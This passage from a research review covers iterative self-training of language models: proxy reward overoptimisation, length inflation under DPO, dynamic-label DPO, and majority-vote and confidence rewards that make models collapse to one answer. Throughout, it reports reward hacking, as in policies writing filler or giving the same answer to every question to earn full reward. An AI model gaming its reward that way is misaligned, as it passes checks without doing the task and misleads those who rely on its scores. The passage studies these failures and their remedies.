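3. The team trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, from the same starting checkpoint every time.
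4. PPO trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

The team ran four rounds of each variant, in nearly all cases with eight random seeds, and compared three design choices.

| Choice | Options | Result in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Using all rounds worked best, especially at 50 to 200 nats |
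| Reward function | Latest reward model, average score of all models, lowest score of any model, or one model with averaged parameters | Similar results with small reward models |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original fine-tuned model, the latest policy, or a mixture | The original model was the most robust |

Retraining the reward model made a large difference. In the first round, the true quality score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high KL, regardless of how the team had combined the preference data. No run reused the first reward model for all four rounds, so the closest comparison with a frozen reward model is the high-KL end of the first round's curve.

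Part of the benefit came from having more labels. Training on all the data meant about 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the first-round models here may have been especially weak. But labels on newer answers helped even without an increase in their number, since reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first.

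Combining several reward models was less useful. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or parameters gave about the same results as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest improved results substantially, and by the fourth round both methods did nearly as well as training one model on all the data.

Most variants gained little after three rounds. The proxy's average score had moved close to the true average by then, but every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round. The averages understated this overoptimisation, because the mismatch between the full distributions of proxy and true scores still grew at high KL.

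### Where the policy restarts

In the runs that restarted from the original model, the restarts partly explain the three-round plateau. Once the reward model is nearly right, training the same starting policy for the same number of steps should produce nearly the same result. A restart removes any bad behavior the policy has learned, but it also discards the improvements, so each round can improve the policy only as much as one training run allows.

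Continuing from the latest policy avoids this limit in principle, but it performed worst. These policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy. The policies' answers had become so predictable that they tried few new ones, even with a new reward model.

The mixture starts each round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters before and after the previous round. It improved steadily but did not catch up with full restarts in four rounds, and it could not recover runs that had badly overoptimised. It benefited considerably from the larger reward model. The team expects it might match or overtake restarts with more rounds.

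These results contradict the optimistic formula for $k$ rounds, which assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped and gains as much each time. A new reward model corrects the signal but does not undo the damage already done to the policy. This matters for iterative DPO, where the policy normally continues from the previous round, although a DPO round may move the policy much less than 6,000 steps of PPO and so do less damage. All the experiments used very small models and a simulated judge whose labels were perfectly consistent, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different with human judges and larger models.

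### Answers that keep getting longer

Growing answer length is the easiest form of overoptimisation to see. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* used one frozen reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used existing answers from a public dataset. In the next two, the policy generated two answers to each prompt and the reward model ranked them. Without a length penalty, answers reached about 5,600 characters by the third round.

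| | Before training | One round of DPO | Three rounds, no penalty | Three rounds, length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 12.4% | 30.4% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 17.7% | 29.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 13.0% | 22.1% | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| MT-Bench | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 7.02 |

The paper's text puts the length-controlled win rate without a penalty at 12%, the figure given earlier, but its results table has 45.5%. The 12 is almost certainly the difference in points between the two win rates. The length-controlled win rate was therefore still far higher than after one round, so the run did not collapse, although length had inflated the raw win rate. The Arena-Hard score fell by 4 points over the same period, which suggests some real degradation, but the benchmark has 500 prompts, so the drop could be partly noise.

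The penalty changes each pair's weight by adding $\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the implicit-reward margin inside the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha=0.02$. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, this adds 2, so the pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$ instead of 0.5. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.88. The loop therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the reward model preferred the shorter answer. The penalty applied from the second round on, and the average answer length stayed between 1,900 and 2,100 characters.

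Even in the run with the length penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% and then 65.8%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found in single-round experiments that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. When a policy can no longer exploit length, it may exploit something else.

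### Robust rewards and dynamic labels

A more general approach is to rely less on doubtful preferences during training. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two errors that can arise when a dataset contains few examples of some kind of answer. Training may promote a poor answer that won its only comparison by luck, or suppress something the model already did well because a good answer lost by luck. Such luck is common, since under the Bradley-Terry model an answer whose reward is 1 lower still wins 27% of the time. They proved that DPO and several variants can make both errors, even when the policy stays close to its reference model.

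Their method, POWER-DL, defends against each separately. To guard against poor answers that look good by chance, it looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function that still fits the preferences reasonably well. The resulting loss resembles DPO's but needs no reference model. It divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length and adds a term that directly raises the probability of chosen answers.

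Against unlucky good answers, it uses *dynamic labels*. Each pair's label $\ell$ starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded preference, and then moves towards the model's own current view:

$$\ell_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,\ell+\gamma\,\sigma(m),$$

where $m$ is the model's current margin in favour of the chosen answer. With $\gamma=0.3$ and $\sigma(m)=0.6$, the label falls from 1 to 0.88. The loss then mixes the original and reversed preferences in the proportions 88 to 12. If many similar pairs point the same way, the model learns the preference before the labels soften much. If a pair is unusual, its label reaches the model's existing view first, and the pair stops having an effect.

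Rashidinejad and Tian tested this over three rounds, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct and using a separate part of one prompt set for each round. They compared POWER-DL with DPO and two of its variants: XPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and normalises for length.

| Length-controlled win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
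| DPO | 33.41% | 40.02% | 42.15% | 42.38% |
| XPO | 33.41% | 40.96% | 41.33% | 42.42% |
| SimPO | 33.41% | 38.91% | 41.15% | 41.97% |
| POWER-DL | 33.41% | 41.42% | 43.48% | 46.55% |

DPO gained 6.61 points, then 2.13, then 0.23, while POWER-DL gained 3.07 points in its last round. On Arena-Hard, DPO rose from 37.8% to 38.8% in the third round and POWER-DL from 39.8% to 42.1%. POWER-DL, the robust method, therefore did better on both tests, but each method has only one result per round, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

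The cause of DPO's plateau is also uncertain. The paper does not report how accurate the labels were in each round or how similar the paired answers became. Its theory concerns random mistakes in human preferences, but a reward model scored the answers in this experiment. A reward model that consistently scores a certain kind of poor answer too highly produces many pairs that agree with one another, and dynamic labels are designed to treat that agreement as evidence that the labels are correct.

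The paper's single-round results also cast doubt on the value of the extra rounds. Trained once on the full set of prompts, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.20% and POWER-DL reached 48.97%, each higher than the same method reached after three rounds on the split set. On Arena-Hard, the three-round versions led by less than a point. Some training settings may have differed, but generating new answers in each round had no clear advantage over training on all the prompts at once.

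## Rewards based on agreement among the model's own answers

Some loops have the policy answer each question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one, without using written grades or a reward model. For a few hundred updates, this can work almost as well in mathematics as training on correct answers. Several teams that trained for longer have seen models collapse until they gave the same answer to every question, which earned full reward because the answers all matched.

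Most of these loops use reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. They update the policy after each small batch of questions, so one *step* is much smaller than a round. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used steps like this:

1. The policy writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, the most common final answer becomes the label.
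3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. One update raises the probability of solutions that earned more than the average for their problem, and lowers the probability of the others. The next step's labels come from the updated policy.

If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625. Each of the 20 then gets a weight of +0.375, and each of the other 12 gets −0.625. If all 32 agree, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the update.

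### Confidence as a reward

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, group majority votes with rewards for the policy's *confidence* in a single answer. Two common versions are negative entropy and self-certainty:

$$r_{\text{ent}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad r_{\text{cert}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D_{\text{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

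Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy's distribution over the next token, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over tokens. Both rewards are high when the policy is nearly certain of each token.

Voting works only when a program can compare the final answers, whereas confidence can score any text. But confidence depends on every token, so a policy can also raise it by writing predictable filler. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model trained to reduce its entropy repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit.

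### One problem in isolation

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what voting does to a single problem with two possible answers, A and B. The policy answers A with probability $p$, and three samples vote. If a sample says A, it earns the reward unless both of the others say B, so its chance of a reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a sample that says B, the chance is $1-p^2$. The average push on the log-odds of A is therefore

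$$F=p(1-p)\Big[\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)-\big(1-p^2\big)\Big]=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is positive if $p$ is above one half and negative if it is below, so the probability of the more common answer rises toward 1. As with sharpening by log-probability, the formula does not depend on which answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that, under majority voting with any number of answers, the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1.

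Suppose a policy gives one answer 45% of the time and another 35%, with the rest spread over other answers. Under the standard objective with $\beta=1$, a round that rewards only the most common answer multiplies its odds by $e\approx2.72$. If the vote always finds that answer, and each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, the shares change like this:

| Share of the policy's answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
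|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| Second most common | 35% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| All others | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

Rewarding agreement more than doubles accuracy when the model's most common answer is right, but cuts it from 35% to 4% when the second most common answer is right. Soon after that drop, a sample of 16 solutions will often contain no correct one.

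A vote over few samples can pick the less common answer, so the starting shares do not fully determine the outcome. With the shares above, the second answer would win roughly three in ten votes when each vote uses 16 samples, and fewer than one in five when each uses 64. A few early wins could make it the more common answer, whether or not it is correct.

### From early gains to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competition problems. Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. For two of the training sets, it matched the accuracy reached by training with correct answers.

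The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on the test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. A run on the easier MATH problems also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

At 16 problems per step, 600 steps use 9,600 problems. The decline on DAPO therefore began before the policy had been trained on every problem once, so repeated training on the same wrong labels is unlikely to be the cause.

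As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the policy diverged abruptly from the original model. It wrote almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behavior is optimal under their reward. The reward requires solutions to the same problem to agree, and a policy that always gives the same answer achieves full agreement whatever the question.

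*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) tested the rewards on more models and subjects, with 1,024 problems in each run. Majority voting helped only the models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

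*Co-rewarding* describes a model trained by majority vote that worked through a problem correctly but then gave the wrong final answer, 0. A model may therefore keep reasoning correctly for a time after its final answer has stopped depending on that reasoning.

Wrong labels alone do not produce this result. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answer to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, although Llama models began to get worse at 50%. Those labels stayed fixed during training, whereas majority-vote labels change with the policy, so a policy can make them easier to match.

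The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues report that rewards of this kind consistently help at first and then do harm, but that small training sets avoid the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences are all wrong. According to Ding, their experiments avoided collapse with 128 problems but not with 512. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained on the 30 problems from one competition, AIME 2024. The policy settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy levelled off without falling.

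### Generating problems that split the vote

In R-Zero, a 2025 method, one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) learns from majority votes on its own solutions. According to He et al., the proposer's reward is highest when the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and it is reduced when the proposer repeats itself. This avoids the shortage of useful problems that slows other loops, because the proposer is rewarded for writing harder problems as the solver improves.

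The same rule keeps the labels doubtful, because a 50% vote share does not show whether the winning answer is right. It may be right on an easy problem, where the other solutions contain scattered errors, but on a hard problem it may be a mistake the model often makes. The proposer receives the same reward in both cases, so label accuracy can fall as problems get harder while the vote share stays at 50%. Checking for this requires known answers, or answers from a stronger outside solver, for a sample of each round's problems.

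Less accurate labels don't necessarily stop the solver from improving. In a 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the training problems, both at the start and 20 steps later. Over those 20 steps, the model's accuracy on the hardest problems in a separate test rose from 19% to 37%.

### Why wrong votes can still give a useful update

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report that experiment in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, one of two accounts from October 2026 that look beyond individual problems. They note that some published gains are hard to explain by considering each problem separately. If training only moved the model's answers to each problem towards the most common one, accuracy on the training problems could not exceed the accuracy of the initial majority votes. TTRL, a majority-vote method that trains on the test questions, exceeded this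 limit on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

The proposed explanation is that all problems share the same parameters, and each update adds up the contributions of a whole batch. In two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution caused less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the harm from wrong labels would depend on whether those in a batch push the parameters in a common direction.

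Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that correct answers would give and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one from majority votes. The second can be split as

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-h)\,G_{\text{true}}+E,$$

where $E$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{true}}$. The number $h$ measures how much of the correct update is missing, which acts like a lower learning rate. Only $E$ changes the direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ labels is wrong, and each error is as large as a correct contribution, then

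$$\frac{\|E\|^2}{\|G_{\text{true}}\|^2}=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the correct contributions of different problems, and $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors. With 30% wrong labels, 256 problems and $\rho_g=0.02$, the ratio $\|E\|/\|G_{\text{true}}\|$ is 0.22 if the errors are unaligned, and a batch ten times larger reduces it to 0.08. If the errors are as aligned as the correct contributions, the ratio is 0.35, and the larger batch only reduces it to 0.31. The larger batch helps less in this case because the sum of unaligned errors grows with the square root of the batch size, while any component they share grows in proportion to it.

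To measure this, the team stored a compressed gradient for every solution so they could calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same solutions. Even two updates from correct labels differ if they come from different problems. The team therefore split the problems into halves and divided the cosine between the vote-based and correct-label updates by the geometric mean of each reward's agreement with itself across the two halves. For Qwen3-1.7B, this gives $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}\approx0.997$. A value of 1 means the two updates would point the same way in a very large batch, and the result was within error of 1 on all five models.

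| Reward, Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
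| Answer length | – | −0.42 |

The two rows with 20.4% wrong rewards are the clearest evidence that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much signal remains. Random flips left the direction unchanged, but moving the reward from the longest correct solutions to the shortest incorrect ones destroyed most of the signal, much as a judge biased towards short answers would.

Training on majority votes can improve a model's answers to problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B initially had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, while only 3 of the other 68 had become wrong. Part of the gain in single-answer accuracy probably came from better formatting, because in a parallel run with correct labels, the share of solutions with a readable final answer rose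 from 67% to 84% in eight steps.

However, votes did not fully replace correct labels. On all of MATH-500, votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for correct labels, but they raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap. Small errors may add up across steps, since errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, well below the 0.40 for correct updates but above the 0.001 for random rewards.

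The comparison of directions covers only problems with both right and wrong solutions, 164 of 256 in the main batch, but voting also trains on problems where every solution is wrong. Including all the problems hardly changed the corrected cosine but raised the ratio $\|E\|/\|G_{\text{true}}\|$ in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

The runs were also short, at 26 steps of two updates each. In the majority-vote run, the policy's entropy rose sharply after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that phase. The rise could be an early sign of the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, where the model wrote nearly random text before its fixed answer. The measurements show that votes give good updates early in training, but their usefulness at that stage is not disputed.

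### Why many problems can collapse together

Ding's account starts from the same fact, that problems share parameters, but follows what happens over time. In his model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and its log-odds are $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$. The parameter $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, while $v$ moves every problem towards the same answer. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this shared influence. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a particular number or for short answers. On average, training changes the log-odds by

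$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ the push from the vote and $\langle F\rangle$ its average over all problems. A problem's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training, so it changes more slowly when there are more problems. The shared parameter receives the push from every problem, so its effect does not shrink with $N$.

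Suppose the model leans towards A on half the problems and towards B on the other half, so the pushes cancel and $\langle F\rangle$ is zero. Chance then moves it slightly towards A on all of them. If the model is still undecided on each problem, the pushes towards A get stronger and those towards B get weaker, so the shared shift grows. With three votes, this happens while the probability of A is between 21% and 79%. Outside that range, the push weakens as the model becomes more confident, and the shift shrinks.

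The outcome is a race. If each problem becomes confident quickly, the shared shift dies out. If there are too many problems, they stay undecided for longer, and the shift has time to flip the weaker side. In simulations, this happened above roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln\big(F^\star/F(a)\big)},$$

where $F(a)$ is the initial push and $F^\star\approx0.096$ is its largest possible value. With $\lambda=0.1$ and problems that start at 62% to 38%, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. Starting at 75% to 25% raised the simulated threshold to 8,740. Problems that started above 79% never flipped, however many there were.

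This would explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained for three passes on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, even though a fixed limit would be a few hundred. One of their two selection rules kept the problems with the most one-sided votes, the ones Ding's model predicts are safe.

Ding tested the cause directly by training small Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The models trained briefly on correct labels, then on majority votes alone. In an ordinary network, collapse became more common as the number of problems increased. For one starting model, it occurred in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

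He then removed the shared direction by feeding the network each input twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancels anything that favours the same answer on every input. None of the 168 runs with this change collapsed, but 335 of 336 collapsed when he added a strong shared bias back.

The first of these results follows partly from the modified network's design. Ding defines collapse as giving the same answer to all inputs, and the modified network cannot do this because swapping the input's halves always reverses its answer. The runs with the bias restored are better evidence, because they show that a shared direction is enough to cause collapse in a network that otherwise learns the task.

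Predictions for particular networks were less successful. In 71% of settings, a simulation based on measurements of the starting network correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. The theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift for one network, yet that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding has not tested the theory on pretrained language models.

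### What would separate the two accounts

The two accounts are compatible on most points. In both, the error rate matters less than whether many problems push the parameters in the same direction. The small alignment that Wilson and colleagues found between errors from different steps could be the start of the shared shift that Ding describes, measured before it becomes large.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, to keep the errors from lining up. Ding's model leads to different advice, because a larger supply of undecided problems gives a shared shift time to grow. In that model, a loop like R-Zero, which aims for 50% confidence, would keep generating problems in the unstable range. The DAPO run declined during its first pass through the data, which suggests that fresh problems are not enough to prevent a decline, but it does not show whether they delay one.

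A useful experiment would train one language model until it collapses, varying the number of distinct problems and the batch size separately. Ding's theory predicts that the number of problems matters a lot and batch size only slightly. In his simulations, making batches 16 times larger raised the threshold by a factor of 2.2. Measuring the alignment of errors throughout the same runs would test the other account, which predicts that alignment rises before accuracy falls. If accuracy collapsed while the errors stayed unaligned, something other than aligned errors would have to be the cause.

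The most direct test would remove the part of each update that makes the same final answer more likely across unrelated problems. If collapse then disappeared while accuracy kept rising, that would be strong evidence that Ding's mechanism operates in real language models. If the model still became confidently wrong, but with different answers to different problems, other shared errors would be the more likely cause.

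### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems falls. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same moment that accuracy fell. Very short solutions are another sign in majority-vote training, according to *Co-rewarding*.

Answer entropy needs to be measured both within each problem and across problems. Within one problem, it approaches zero whenever the policy becomes certain, even if the policy is right. Across problems, it should stay high if the correct answers differ. For example, if a policy is certain of its answer to each of 1,000 problems, the entropy of the pooled answers is $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats if all the answers differ and zero if they are all the same. Token entropy can stay high after the policy collapses, since the policy may write random text before a completely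 predictable answer.

A policy can have high pooled entropy and still fail at the task. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. When strong enough, this reward prevented the single-answer collapse in all 24 runs, but accuracy still fell to chance. The networks had learned another rule that split the inputs evenly but was unrelated to the task. Detecting this kind of failure requires problems with known answers.

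### Remedies

Early stopping is the simplest remedy with good evidence behind it. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known correct answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets, so this small sample was enough to choose a good stopping point. Early stopping keeps the early gains but does not make further training useful.

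The votes can also come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so that the policy can no longer raise its reward by changing the labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this gave stable training and similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the starting model were almost as accurate as current ones (33% against 35%) but produced only 63% of the correct update, against 98% for current labels. This smaller effective update may partly explain why frozen labels are more stable. It would also explain why current labels can look better in a short run and worse in a long one.

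*Co-rewarding* also measures agreement across rephrased versions of each question. A model that answered 0 to every question would still earn the maximum reward, so the method does not rule out this kind of collapse. But it prevented collapse in runs where three other self-rewarding methods failed, and it typically did better than voting on the original questions, the rephrased ones or both.

Preparing the model before reinforcement learning can also help. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B had gained nothing from majority-vote training. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning, and majority-vote training then produced modest gains. The gains were much larger when they trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning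 did not work, even after this extra training.

He et al. see more promise in rewards that do not come from the policy's own certainty. They tested self-verification on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and report what they call preliminary evidence of continued improvement without the usual decline.

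## Declines that a weak signal does not explain

A model can get worse between rounds even if its labels are as accurate as before. Each round also changes the model that training starts from, the reference model, the distance from the original model and, in many loops, how many times the policy has seen the same prompts. Any of these changes can make scores level off or fall, so a drop in scores is not enough to conclude that the judge got worse.

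### Code training with tests as the judge

In programming, tests can label solutions without a model's judgement. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used them to train Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. A simple reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE then raised the probability of the solutions that passed. A wrong program can pass if the tests are incomplete, but the tests stay the same whatever the policy writes.

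In one run of 200 steps, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The problems came from the same collection throughout, so a change of task cannot explain the fall. Lin proposes that the early steps strengthen useful behaviors the model already had, while later steps narrow it to a few brittle patterns. The experiments did not measure how varied the solutions were, so this remains a guess.

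Correct rewards can narrow a policy, though. Suppose a problem can be solved in two equally good ways, and the policy samples 16 solutions that all pass, 10 written one way and 6 the other. This version of REINFORCE raises the probability of all 16, so the way that happens to be sampled more often gains more, which makes it more likely to be sampled more often at the next step too. GRPO, a related method, avoids this because it compares each reward with the average for the problem, so a problem on which all 16 pass has no effect.

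The 200-step run used a single random seed. Lin also used several seeds to train chains of ten 20-step stages, each continuing from the one before, and tested several remedies in these chains. One remedy, early stopping, ran each stage for three more steps than the previous stage took to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. The next stage then started from the peak checkpoint instead of the last one.

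| Qwen 2.5 7B after ten stages | Pass rate | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final pass rate, and early stopping also used about 55% of the computing time. But the untrained model had scored 25%, so every method made the model worse by this measure. At 3B, the best method was a controller that reviewed each finished stage before deciding how to continue. It reached 9.5%, compared with 8.2% for early stopping and 4.9% for plain REINFORCE.

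GRPO did not remove the drops within stages. On average, the pass rate ended 17.6 points below the stage's peak with REINFORCE and 16.5 points below it with GRPO. Later stages did hold their level better with GRPO. Adding early stopping to GRPO improved the result for two of three seeds, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third seed's chain was at about 33% after nine stages, peaked at 35% in the tenth and fell to zero by the end of that stage. Lin considers such sudden late failures the main unsolved problem, because most of a drop typically came in a single step near the end of a stage, which left no time to react.

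### Was it really a collapse?

These results are hard to interpret because of how Lin measured the pass rate. According to the paper's appendix, Lin scored each step by drawing one problem at random and taking the share of 16 solutions to it that passed. A hard problem drawn after an easy one would therefore look like a collapse. Some figures for the long chains, such as 28.08%, must average over more than 16 solutions, but several other results suggest that the choice of problem mattered a great deal.

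In one experiment with 50-step stages, Lin tested whether a KL penalty would prevent the decline. The first stage ended with a pass rate of 6% without a penalty, 7% with a fixed penalty and 0% with one that increased over time. The next stage continued from these models, yet its pass rates began at 63%, 56% and 63%, respectively. The models recovered in one step, so they had not forgotten how to program.

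Another experiment restarted training for 20 steps from different points of the 200-step run. The restart from step 50, near the peak, ended at a pass rate of 81%, while the one from step 150, after the apparent collapse, ended at zero. But the pass rates averaged over each restart were nearly the same, at 27% and 24%, which weakens Lin's conclusion that the choice of checkpoint matters enormously.

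Scores on other problems also do not match the training scores. One REINFORCE chain ended at 0.9% in Python, but its final model solved 22.3% of a set of C++ problems. After five stages of plain training, 7B models scored 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. A 32B model without this training scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets.

A noisy score also produces a gap between the peak and final scores even without a real decline, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements is usually well above the last. None of the 97 stages Lin analysed in the 7B chains fell by more than 50 points, so the chains did not reproduce the fall from 81% to nearly zero. The training was probably unstable, and some of the differences between methods may be real. But the study is weak evidence that a correct reward leads to collapse. Testing every checkpoint on the same few hundred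 problems would show much more clearly whether it does.

### Training again on the same pairs

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, which proposes a method called DICE, provides a cleaner example. It compared three sources of labels, starting from two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In DICE, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, each answer is scored by the policy's own implicit reward minus a length penalty, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. A second loop used the policy's written grades instead. The remaining runs trained again on about 10,000 of the original UltraFeedback pairs.

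| Length-controlled win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, implicit reward (DICE) | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr 7B, written grades | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr 7B, original pairs | 12.69% | 13.40% | 4.96% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, implicit reward (DICE) | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama 3 8B, written grades | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
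| Llama 3 8B, original pairs | 18.20% | 20.22% | 21.04% | – |

Worse labels can't explain Zephyr's fall from 13.40% to 4.96%, because both rounds used the same pairs and labels. Its Arena-Hard score also fell, from 14.13% to 1.89%. The team suggests that the model overfitted and that the old answers had become too different from the ones it now wrote. Llama 3 improved slightly under the same treatment, so repeating the data is not always harmful.

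DICE's own third-round drop, in which both models lost nearly 7 points of win rate, is harder to explain. The team notes that it used the same prompts in every round, whereas other loops use new ones, and suggests that fresh prompts might reduce the drop. This is reasonable, and the fall in Llama 3's written-grade loop, which also reused its prompts, is consistent with it. But the two loops shared other features, including a $\beta$ that the team tuned in the first round and then left unchanged, and the team did not run a third round with new prompts.

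A weaker judge could also be responsible. In the first round, Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. DICE does not report this figure for later rounds, although the judge changes every round. It computes each round's implicit reward by comparing the two most recent models, so the third round's judge favours whatever the second round had just made more likely. The loop in the CREAM experiments also used implicit rewards, and in at least one model it degraded because of bad labels.

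The team found that mixing old pairs with new ones helped, even though Zephyr got much worse when it trained on old pairs alone. Zephyr's best score over two rounds was 20.71% when half of its pairs came from the original dataset and 18.88% when none did. Llama 3 did best when only a tenth of its pairs were old, which raised its score by 0.6 points.

### A constant rate of wrong labels

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, controlled the label errors directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on prompts from Anthropic's collection of helpful conversations. The first round used human preferences. In the next two, the policy generated new answers and a fixed reward model, UltraRM-13B, labelled the pairs. In every round, they then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10% of pairs.

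Plain iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1-nano in the second round, then fell to 23.4% in the third. The researchers attribute the drop to using the previous round's policy as the reference model, because any errors that policy learned carry over into the next round.

Their remedy is to build the reference model from all the policies so far, by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

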